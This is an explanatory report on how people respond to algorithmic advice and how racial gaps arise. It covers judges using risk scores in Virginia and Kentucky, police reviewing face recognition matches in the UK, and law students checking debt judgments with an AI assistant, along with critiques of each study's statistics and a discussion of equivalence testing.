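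| Part of the evaluation | Source |
|---|---|
| Sentences, defendants' race and new felony convictions within three years of release | Real records |
| The tool's recommendations and whether judges followed them | Real records |
| What each judge would have decided without the tool | Estimated from 15,106 earlier cases |
| Which recommendations each judge would follow in a given case | Estimated from 7,327 cases in 2003 and 2004 |
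| Decisions with three alternative models | Simulated |

The simulation assumed that judges would follow a new model in the same kinds of cases in which they had followed Virginia's. Ge and colleagues then compared each judge's estimated decisions with and without each model:

| Model | Effect on accuracy | Effect on the racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's tool | Worse for nearly every judge | Wider for nearly every judge |
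| Most accurate model | Much better overall | Wider for 54% of judges |
| Most accurate model with equal opportunity | Better on average, worse for 27% of judges | Narrower on average, wider for 14% of judges |
| Compliance-robust model | Better for almost every judge | Slightly wider for 2 of 170 judges |

The model that was fair in isolation still narrowed the average judge's gap, so selective compliance did not cancel its benefits. The compliance-robust model has the advantage of avoiding making some judges less fair. Ge and colleagues also looked at 21 judges whose gaps widened with all three other models. When the advice was more lenient than their own view, these judges were more likely to follow it if the defendant was white.

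The favourable result for the compliance-robust model follows partly from the method, which guarantees that the gap won't widen if the estimates of the judges' own decisions are right. The evaluation mainly shows that those estimates were good enough for the guarantee to hold in later cases. It cannot show that real judges would respond to the new model as assumed in the simulation.

The estimates also depend on inferring what judges thought. Ge and colleagues assumed a judge saw a defendant as low-risk if the sentence was far below the guidelines, such as no jail when the guidelines recommended jail. But a judge might be lenient for another reason, such as the defendant's age.

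### What happened in Virginia's courts

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, had studied the same reform by comparing changes in sentences for defendants who were eligible for a score with changes for those who were not. This design helps separate the real tool's effect from other changes in the courts at the time, which Ge and colleagues' before-and-after comparison cannot do.

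Judges gave the score some weight. Defendants just below the cutoff for a low-risk recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. The overall rate of incarceration did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

They also found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Ge and colleagues' result was much worse, with the gap widening for nearly every judge, but they measured something different because they looked only at people who did not reoffend. The statewide result is still the better guide to the tool's effect because it uses a comparison with ineligible defendants.

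Racial disparities grew in the courts where the score seemed to influence judges most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. When the final version of the paper was accepted for publication, Stevenson (2024) wrote that the tool had not affected racial disparities, probably because judges had already been sentencing unequally.

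A separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions had somewhat different results. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports that the recommendations made low-risk offenders significantly more likely to avoid incarceration, but that judges appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

Judges who follow only some recommendations can also protect a group. Virginia's tool gave young defendants high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that full compliance would have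 reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

### The same bail recommendation in different counties

Kentucky's bail reform comes closest to the probation example. Judges there already knew whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. About 90% of cases qualified, but before the law, judges had granted such release in only 32% of them, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025).

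*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these cases, before and after the law, with high-risk cases, which received no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference was statistically significant and also appeared between defendants with identical scores.

Before the law, judges released 31.2% of white defendants and 29.8% of Black defendants without money bail, a gap of 1.4 points. Afterwards, the gap was 9.3 points. If judges had followed every recommendation to release without money bail and required money bail from everyone else, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because the groups had different risk levels. Most of the new gap therefore came from how judges used the recommendations.

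The racial difference arose mostly because judges in counties with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often overall, not because individual judges followed it more often for white defendants. When Albright allowed each judge to have their own overall response to the recommendation, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer significant. The gap across the state can therefore widen even when each judge treats both groups alike.

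The compliance-robust standard would probably have prevented this, but only by ruling out the reform. White defendants already had a slightly higher rate of release without money bail, so under the standard a model could not have recommended it for them any more often. Both groups benefited from the recommendation, so ruling it out shows a weakness of a standard based only on gaps between groups.

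Albright suggests that the recommendation gave elected judges political cover, since the legislature would share the blame if someone a judge released committed a crime. That cover may have been weaker in more racially mixed counties. Albright (2025), a revision of the paper with the same title, leaves the racial comparison out of the abstract and introduction. The comparison also measures only leniency, so it doesn't show whether judges released the right people.

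Low compliance is common elsewhere too. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

### The same score for Black and white defendants

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an early experiment on whether people respond to a risk score differently depending on the defendant's race. In June 2018, 554 online workers estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested if released before trial. Each worker judged 25 defendants from a pool of 500. All the workers saw the defendants' race, gender and criminal history, and about half also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race or gender.

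The score made participants' predictions more accurate for both groups. On Green and Chen's accuracy measure, it closed 59% of the gap between unaided people and the model for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants. But participants with the score still wrongly predicted a violation for 18.3% of the Black defendants who committed none, compared with 9.0% of the white defendants who committed none.

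When the score was higher than unaided people's average estimate, it influenced participants more if the defendant was Black. Participants moved 68% of the way towards the score for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants, which Green and Chen describe as a 26% stronger influence. The average increase in estimated risk was 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference of only about one point. This difference was statistically significant when Green and Chen treated each prediction separately, but not when they averaged the predictions for each defendant. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, participants moved about 60% of the way towards it for both groups.

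Participants also estimated a higher risk than the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Once Green and Chen accounted for the score and the defendant's record, race had no significant relationship with these departures. Participants had raised their estimates for people with more prior arrests and convictions, which the score already took into account. Black defendants had longer records on average, so counting the same information twice affected them more.

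Participants in the 2018 experiment gave answers that affected nobody's freedom. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that lay participants in such studies make predictions, whereas experts make decisions. A judge must also weigh a defendant's liberty against the risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, argue that better predictions may not improve such decisions if the score makes officials care more about risk and less about other goals. The 2018 experiment is therefore weak evidence about how judges behave, though it is good evidence that equal gains in accuracy can hide unequal responses.

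### Showing people a model's bias

If selective compliance comes from people's own biases, a warning about bias might reduce it. The parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* tested this with 48 non-expert Americans. They decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles showed race, sex and criminal history. The researchers had balanced the profiles so that race and sex did not predict who would reoffend.

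Each participant worked under three conditions: without advice, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The advice and the charts were simulated. The advice was right exactly half the time, so it could not help anyone decide, and the amount of bias in each chart was random.

The gaps in the table are the average size of the difference between groups in each participant's decisions, whichever group it favoured. The last row is a rough estimate of the accuracy gap that would appear if participants had no bias.

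| | No advice | Advice | Advice with chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Precision of denials | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in denial rates by sex (points) | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Gap in denial rates by race (points) | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
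| Accuracy gap expected by chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the precision of denials (the share of denied candidates who went on to reoffend) rose significantly at each step. The gaps in accuracy and denial rates narrowed significantly, and the researchers concluded that the explanations had made people fairer.

A simpler explanation is the number of decisions each participant made. Someone who judges only four men and four women will often do better on one group by luck. With 16 of each, the difference due to luck is usually smaller. The accuracy gaps shrank about as fast as expected from chance alone, and all of them were slightly smaller than the gap expected from an unbiased person. They are no evidence that participants were biased at the start or became less so. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the different numbers of decisions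 would not matter, but the comparison with chance suggests that they did.

The rise in precision is also doubtful. Half of the candidates in each condition went on to reoffend. If participants were right about 60% of the time, at least 55% of all their denials combined must have been right, yet the reported precision without advice is 45.3%. An average of individual participants' scores can be lower than that minimum if, for example, participants who denied nobody are scored as zero. A participant would be more likely to deny nobody in eight decisions than in 32, so precision could appear to rise without any change in judgment.

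Participants also found the system harder to use with the charts. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would make the test much better. So would advice that was right more than half the time, because people would then have a reason to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### When the record is wrong

Studies of risk scores usually judge a decision by whether the defendant was later arrested or convicted. These records are incomplete because they can't show whether someone who was detained would have reoffended if released. McKay notes that only lenient mistakes become visible, which may push judges to be harsher. Green and Chen could use data only on defendants whom courts had released. Virginia's records covered nearly everyone, because almost all the defendants had left custody by 2010, but time in custody can change whether a person reoffends.

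An arrest also depends on what the police do. Stevenson and Doleac warn that even a count of prior convictions may reflect racial differences in policing and prosecution as much as differences in crime. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reports that rearrest over time differed by race even among people with the same scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts use. Arrest records alone cannot show whether the scores missed real differences in people's circumstances or the police were more likely to arrest one group for the same behaviour.

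Unequal policing could make predictions look less accurate for one group than for another when there is no real difference. Suppose 30 of 100 people in each of two groups commit another crime, and someone correctly predicts which people will. Police arrest 18 of the 30 in one group and 12 of the 30 in the other. A researcher relying on arrest records would count 12 correct predictions as errors in the first group and 18 in the second, and would report accuracy of 88% and 82%, even though every prediction was correct.

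## People who check face recognition matches

Software can also affect whom police arrest. When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, face recognition can find similar faces among millions of photographs, and a person then decides whether any of them shows the suspect. If the software wrongly picks out people from one group more often than people from others, the person checking the matches could remove that difference, pass it on or add to it.

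### How a search works

UK police forces search about 19 million photographs of people in custody, held on the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test. A typical search has five steps:

1. An operator uploads a picture of the suspect, often from CCTV or a doorbell camera.
2. The software scores how similar each photograph in the database is to that picture.
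3. It lists the most similar faces, leaving out any that score below a *threshold*.
4. The operator compares the faces and confirms or rejects the possible matches.
5. An investigating officer checks a confirmed match and should look for other evidence before acting on it.

In some identity checks at a border, the software compares a traveller's face with only one stored photograph, and an officer may review the result.

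A *false match* occurs when the software treats photographs of two different people as showing the same person. For one-to-one checks, testers report the *false match rate*, the share of pairs of different people that the software accepts. For searches, they report the *false positive identification rate*, the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one face above the threshold.

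The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2022), gives a formula that links the false match rate to the chance that a search wrongly returns someone. If the false match rate is one in a million, that chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N* for a search of *N* photographs, or about 16% for 180,000 photographs and practically 100% for 19 million. Searches therefore need much stricter thresholds than one-to-one checks. Some algorithms don't follow the formula closely. The formula also implies that a group with more photographs in the database will have more false matches, because look-alikes tend to come from the same group.

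### How checking a match differs from labelling a picture

In the FACET photograph task, participants chose an occupation for whatever picture they were given. Someone checking face matches sees only faces the software selected for their similarity to the suspect, so they never see the easy cases, in which two people look nothing alike.

The harm also falls on someone else. In a police search, a false match does nothing to the unknown person in the CCTV picture, but it can make a suspect of someone whose photograph is in the database. (If an officer photographs a person in the street and searches for them, the person photographed is the one at risk.)

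The gain formula is a poor fit here because it starts from people's accuracy without the aid, and nobody can look through 19 million photographs unaided. A more useful quantity is the number of wrong people whom reviewers confirm. If each false search returns one person, it is:

wrongful confirmations = searches for people not in the database × false positive identification rate × share of false matches that reviewers accept

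### Official tests of the UK police system

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that the UK database uses, made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 photographs, a third each of Asian, Black and white people. The table shows how often a search wrongly returned someone when the volunteer was not in the database. The last row shows how often the software found volunteers who were in the database.

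| Person searched for | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% |
| Women | 41.7% | 18.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Men | 23.2% | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Aged 12 to 20 | 33.8% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
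| Aged 21 to 29 | 44.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Aged 30 to 41 | 36.9% | 15.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 15.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| **Right person found (everyone)** | **99.8%** | **99.5%** | **99.0%** | **97.4%** |

At 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was over 100 times the rate for white people. The rate was clearly higher for Black people, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the figure for white people equals its own standard error, as one would expect if a single volunteer had caused all the false matches in that group. The ratio was about 10 at 0.75 and about 4 at 0.70.

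A strict match threshold of 0.90 eliminated the unequal false matches, but the software missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 86.9% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91.3% of white and 97.9% of Asian volunteers.

Police chiefs have already faced this trade-off. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that the chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, then reversed the decision a month later. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of losing leads. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office's *Summary* puts the rate of finding the right person at over 99% at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, that rate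 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

Who the software wrongly identifies also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at 0.70 as if the searches had followed the ethnic and gender mix of people arrested. Black people made up just under 10% of those arrests but 25% of the people the software wrongly ranked first. The real database has a different ethnic mix from the test database, so its results would differ.

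### The replacement, and tests in the United States

The UK database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, although the company has reached version 5.9, according to *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the trade publication Biometric Update that upgrades had greatly reduced bias. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, to replace Cognitec's.

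In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale. At a looser threshold of 2010, it wrongly returned a match for 6.6% of Black, 6.3% of Asian and 3.5% of white volunteers. Those differences were not statistically significant, but volunteers aged 42 and over had a significantly lower rate (2.8%) than younger ones.

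This is a large improvement, but false matches could still occur in use. Even if the true rate were nearly 0.1%, a test of 3,914 searches could find no false matches. The police database is about 100 times larger than the test database, which could raise a rate of 0.1% to almost 10%. The test pictures were also much clearer than a typical CCTV image.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covered 189 algorithms from many companies and 18.27 million photographs, and most of the algorithms showed differences between demographic groups. The technology vendor Verihubs quotes a more extreme example from NIST's 2022 report. At one threshold, an algorithm wrongly matched about one in every 25,000 pairs of different Polish men between 35 and 50, but about one in every 35 pairs of different Nigerian women over 65, a rate about 700 times as high. These rates are for one-to-one comparisons, like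 those at a border, so they cannot be compared directly with the British search figures. NIST last updated its table of one-to-one results by age, sex and race in March 2025, according to its *FRTE Demographics* page.

### Do reviewers catch false matches?

The British tests measured only the software's lists. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people spot the software's false matches. They ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of about 2,000 people and picked out pairs of different people that each algorithm would accept as the same person. They sorted these pairs into three bands by the strictest threshold at which the algorithm would still accept them, then took the highest-scoring pairs in each band.

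The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of them false matches and three showing the same person. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same, and the researchers counted "not sure" as different.

The table shows how often reviewers accepted false matches. The figures for each algorithm are calculated from the published measures of reviewers' sensitivity and bias.

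| Algorithm's false match rate | All | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% |

At the strictest settings, reviewers detected 79% of false matches, down from 91.5%. The share they accepted more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%. Edakoth and colleagues mistakenly write that detection fell by more than half.

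A stricter threshold leads to far fewer wrongful confirmations, even though each remaining false match is harder to catch. Out of 10 million comparisons between different people, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, of which reviewers would accept about 880 at the rates in the table. A rate of 1 in 100,000 produces 100 false matches, of which reviewers would accept fewer than 30.

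In the strictest band, reviewers accepted significantly more false matches from algorithms B and C than from A and D. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that equally accurate algorithms can differ in how well they suit human review. That may be true, but each algorithm contributed only three false matches per band, and about 200 people judged the same three, so one or two unusually similar pairs could account for much of the difference.

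The researchers recorded the reviewers' age, sex and race to check that the sample was balanced, but did not compare how well different reviewers performed, or whether people caught false matches more often for some groups of faces than for others. The experiment therefore gives a plausible overall rate of human error but no evidence on whether human review narrows or widens a gap between demographic groups.

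### When reviewers know what the software decided

Edakoth and colleagues did not tell reviewers the algorithm's decision, because earlier experiments had found that knowing it can bias people's judgments. In practice, reviewers usually know that the software has rated the faces as similar. In earlier work Edakoth and colleagues summarize, people working with face recognition sometimes made the combined result worse, either by missing the algorithm's errors or by overruling it when it was right. Poor images made these mistakes more likely.

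Reviewers in the 2026 experiment also rejected a third of the pairs that really showed the same person, all of which the algorithms had matched correctly. Knowing the algorithm's answer might have prevented some of these mistakes, but it could also persuade people to accept false matches. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people switched to wrong advice about 20% of the time. If reviewers switched as often, they would accept about 37% of false matches in the strictest band instead of 21%. No experiment has tested this estimate, and trained operators may resist the software's suggestion better than volunteers.

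### From unequal false matches to unequal confirmations

Imagine police run 10,000 searches for Black people and 10,000 for white people, none of whom are in the database. The software has the false positive rates from the British test, and each search that gives a false positive returns one person of the same race as the person searched for. Reviewers wrongly accept 20% of the false matches in each group.

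| Threshold | False matches, Black | False matches, white | Wrongly confirmed, Black | Wrongly confirmed, white | Rejection rate for Black people that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5,100 | 1,160 | 1,020 | 232 | 95.5% |
| 0.75 | 2,370 | 240 | 474 | 48 | 98.0% |
| 0.80 | 550 | 4 | 110 | 0.8 | 99.9% |

When reviewers reject 80% of the false matches in each group, the ratio between the groups doesn't change. At 0.75, they wrongly confirm about ten Black people for every white person, the same ratio as in the software's errors. To close the gap, they would have to accept only 2% of false matches for Black people while accepting 20% for white people. Even if they accepted every false match for white people, they would have to reject 90% of false matches for Black people.

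A second check by an equally careful officer would reduce the confirmations at 0.75 to about 95 and 10. That is much better for everyone, but the ratio is still about ten to one. This estimate is correct only if the second officer judges independently, which is less likely if they know a trained operator has already confirmed the match.

Reviewers may reject a smaller share of false matches for Black people than for white people. In the British test, 23% of the searches for Black people that returned a wrong person at a threshold of 0.75 also did so at 0.80, compared with about 2% of those for white people. False matches for Black people therefore tended to have higher scores, and Edakoth and colleagues found that people accept high-scoring false matches more often. If reviewers accepted 20% of false matches above 0.80 and 10% of those below it, the ratio between the two groups at 0.75 would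 rise from about 10 to 12.

Whether human review narrows the gap between groups depends on why false matches of Black faces get higher scores. If the software has found unusually similar faces, reviewers will struggle to tell them apart too. But if it is poor at distinguishing Black faces, reviewers might notice obvious differences that it missed, which would narrow the gap. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers false matches from each group and recording how many they accept.

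### Arrests after a confirmed match

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at home in Southampton. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that Cognitec software had matched him with CCTV footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Officers held him for nearly ten hours. According to Choudhury, the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard, and the officers who came to interview him said they could see it was someone else.

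Officers had carried out the required human check. Thames Valley Police said the investigating officers based the arrest on their own visual assessment after the match. The force denied racial profiling but told Choudhury that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the software. The database contained Choudhury's photograph only because police had already wrongly arrested him once, in 2021.

In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective over a 2024 arrest for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the complaint alleges that the detective relied solely on a face match, although the police department's policy treated matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed, ruling that police cannot arrest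 someone on an uncorroborated match. The court has not decided whether the detective is liable.

The safeguards have failed in other cases too. In November 2026, British police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. Some users had also uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. These findings come from Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes coverage in the Guardian.

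Wrongful arrests show how review can fail, but not how often it fails or whether it fails more for one group. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, while CBS News put the number at over a dozen that June. Neither count includes the false matches that reviewers correctly rejected, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. Even if most of the people wrongly arrested were Black, the cause could be the software, the reviewers, the racial mix of the people police search for, or how readily officers make an arrest.

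Known cases also don't include every mistake, because someone who answers a few questions and goes home may never learn that a face match led police to them. Wilding and Boffey found that UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, about two months before police arrested Choudhury.

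## Reviewing debt judgments with an assistant tested for equal accuracy

A court attorney reviewing a debt claim can look up the answer in the case file, while someone checking a face match has little to go on besides two pictures. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant that points attorneys to the relevant page of the file. They also tested whether it was equally accurate for defendants whose names suggested different races and genders, using a method that can show a gap is small.

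### What reviewers check

A court can enter a *default judgment* against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, 6% of defendants respond, so usually only the court checks the plaintiff's evidence. Many plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and try to collect them.

A debt buyer in California cannot get a default judgment unless it files business records and a copy of the contract or a similar document, backed by a sworn declaration, according to Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020). If the buyer has not complied, the court must refuse the judgment and may dismiss the case, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

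Worledge and colleagues grouped the rules into seven requirements:

| Requirement | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Last payment date | Evidence supports the date, and the company sued within four years of it |
| Charge-off balance | Evidence supports the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt |
| Debtor's address | Evidence supports the last address the lender had |
| Chain of title | Evidence shows every company that has owned the debt since the write-off |
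| Agreement to debt | The complaint includes a contract or a suitable monthly statement |
| Sworn declaration | Someone who knows the records has signed one |
| Consistent request | The company asks for no more than it did in its complaint |

The court's attorneys handle up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although a typical file has 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had defects that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

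The Default Assistant uses GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025. For each requirement, the assistant finds relevant pages, extracts quotes and tables, and confirms that they appear in the file. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the evidence.

### Reviewers with and without the assistant

The participants were 66 law students who were new to this kind of review. They trained for 80 minutes and were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Both groups had the same files, a checklist and ten minutes per case. If time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied. The researchers measured accuracy against the majority view of three trained annotators.

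The analysis covers 204 reviews in each condition. (If all 66 participants had completed their 12 assigned cases, there would have been 792 reviews in total, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

| Requirement | Tool alone | Unaided reviewers | Assisted reviewers | Tool's advantage (points) | Reviewers' gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 87% | 78% | 88% | 9 | 10 |
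| Charge-off balance | 94% | 86% | 95% | 8 | 9 |
| Debtor's address | 89% | 85% | 92% | 4 | 7 |
| Chain of title | 92% | 88% | 93% | 4 | 5 |
| Agreement to debt | 96% | 95% | 98% | 1 | 3 |
| Sworn declaration | 98% | 97% | 99% | 1 | 2 |
| Consistent request | 93% | 90% | 91% | 3 | 0 |

The last two columns are rounded from exact figures. On average, the assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by 26%. On six of the seven requirements, assisted reviewers were at least as accurate as the tool alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. On the seventh, the consistency of the request, the tool was more accurate than unaided reviewers, but using it barely improved their accuracy. The assisted reviewers' lead over the tool was not statistically significant.

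Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that AI support can cut errors by 53% and time by 33%. Those figures match the largest statistically significant reductions for single requirements in an earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). In the later version, errors fell by about 45% across all seven requirements.

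### Which mistakes the assistant prevented

A wrongly rejected requirement delays a company with a valid claim, while a missed defect can cost a debtor money they may not owe. The published rates imply these numbers of errors in 1,428 decisions, of which 89 concerned real defects:

| | Valid requirements rejected | Defects missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewers | 145 | 22 | 167 |
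| Assisted reviewers | 77 | 14 | 91 |
| Someone who approves everything | 0 | 89 | 89 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections, which mainly helps debt buyers. Assisted reviewers also caught eight more defects, six of them inconsistent requests. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reviewer protects debtors, because someone who approved every requirement would have been as accurate as the assisted reviewers but missed every defect.

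The assistant could have a different effect in court. The students rejected many valid requirements, whereas the court granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with major defects. The assistant might help staff who rarely reject requests mainly by drawing their attention to defects.

### How often reviewers accepted wrong advice

The tool's accuracy implies 106 wrong recommendations. Worledge and colleagues report that assisted reviewers caught most of the tool's mistakes. They chart the counts for each requirement but don't give an overall rate. If reviewers caught more than half, they accepted at most 52 wrong recommendations, so at least 39 of their 91 errors came from rejecting correct ones.

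Assisted reviewers relied on wrong advice less than people in the 2019 hiring experiment, whose decisions matched between half and four-fifths of the models' mistakes. Still, for most requirements, unaided reviewers were right slightly more often than assisted reviewers in the cases the tool got wrong, which suggests that its advice misled some people.

### How to show that a gap is small

Researchers often test for a gap between groups by checking whether the data are inconsistent with no difference. If the result is not significant, they may conclude that the groups are equal. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes this as a common mistake. A small or noisy study can easily miss a large gap.

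An *equivalence test* asks whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual version, two one-sided tests:

1. Choose a tolerance, the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out a difference beyond the tolerance in favour of the first group.
3. Test whether they rule out a difference beyond the tolerance in favour of the second group.
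4. If they rule out both, conclude that the groups are equivalent within the tolerance.

At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the tolerance. Here are four hypothetical audits with a tolerance of 2 percentage points:

| Cases per group | Accuracy for each group | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
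|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90%, 86% | −3.5 to 11.5 | No significant difference | Inconclusive |
| 20,000 | 90%, 89.9% | −0.4 to 0.6 | No significant difference | Equivalent |
| 20,000 | 90%, 89% | 0.5 to 1.5 | Significant difference | Equivalent |
| 20,000 | 90%, 85% | 4.5 to 5.5 | Significant difference | Not equivalent |

The ordinary test gives the first two audits the same result, although the first does not rule out a gap of 11 points. In the third, the gap is real but smaller than the tolerance.

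The difference matters when a company has to prove its system is fair, because with an ordinary test it could pass by collecting too little data to reveal a problem. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) propose equivalence tests for audits of insurance prices and similar systems. The verdict can be pass, fail or insufficient information, so a company with too little data could not pass.

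An equivalence test may be too demanding for other purposes. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes formal audits from early screening, where missing a serious gap may do more harm than raising a false alarm.

### The same files with different names

Worledge and colleagues took 155 case files and made eight versions of each, replacing the defendant's name with one typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white women or men. They ran the assistant on every version and compared its average accuracy across the seven requirements. The last column below is calculated from their p-values.

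| Names compared | Difference in accuracy (points) | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 0.76 | 0.1 to 1.4 |
| Asian and Hispanic | 0.60 | −0.8 to 2.0 |
| Asian and Black | 0.51 | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| Hispanic and white | −0.46 | −1.8 to 0.9 |
| White and Black | 0.37 | −1.0 to 1.7 |
| Asian and white | 0.14 | −1.3 to 1.5 |
| Hispanic and Black | −0.09 | −1.4 to 1.3 |

All seven comparisons passed with a tolerance of 2 points, though the one between Asian and Hispanic names only narrowly. The gender comparison had the largest estimated difference but also the strongest evidence of equivalence, because each file had four versions per gender and only two per racial group.

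None of the comparisons would have passed with a tolerance of 1 point. Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to justify their tolerance, but Worledge and colleagues do not explain why they chose 2 points. One extra mistake lowers the tool's accuracy on a case by a seventh, or about 14 points, so a 2-point gap would mean one extra wrong recommendation in every seven cases for one group. That is substantial for a tool that makes about one mistake in every two cases.

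An equally accurate tool could also harm groups unequally, as did the hypothetical judge whose mistakes were all detentions in one group and all releases in the other. The tool could pass the test even if it missed more defects for one group and raised more false alarms for another. Testing for each kind of mistake separately would reveal this, but would require many more files because defects are rare.

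### The tool passed, and nobody tested the reviewers

The equivalence test covered only the tool. The law students did not review the files with swapped names, and Worledge and colleagues did not compare the students' accuracy between groups of defendants. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that changing the name in a file makes little difference to the assistant's average accuracy, but it does not show whether reviewers were equally accurate for each group, with or without the assistant.

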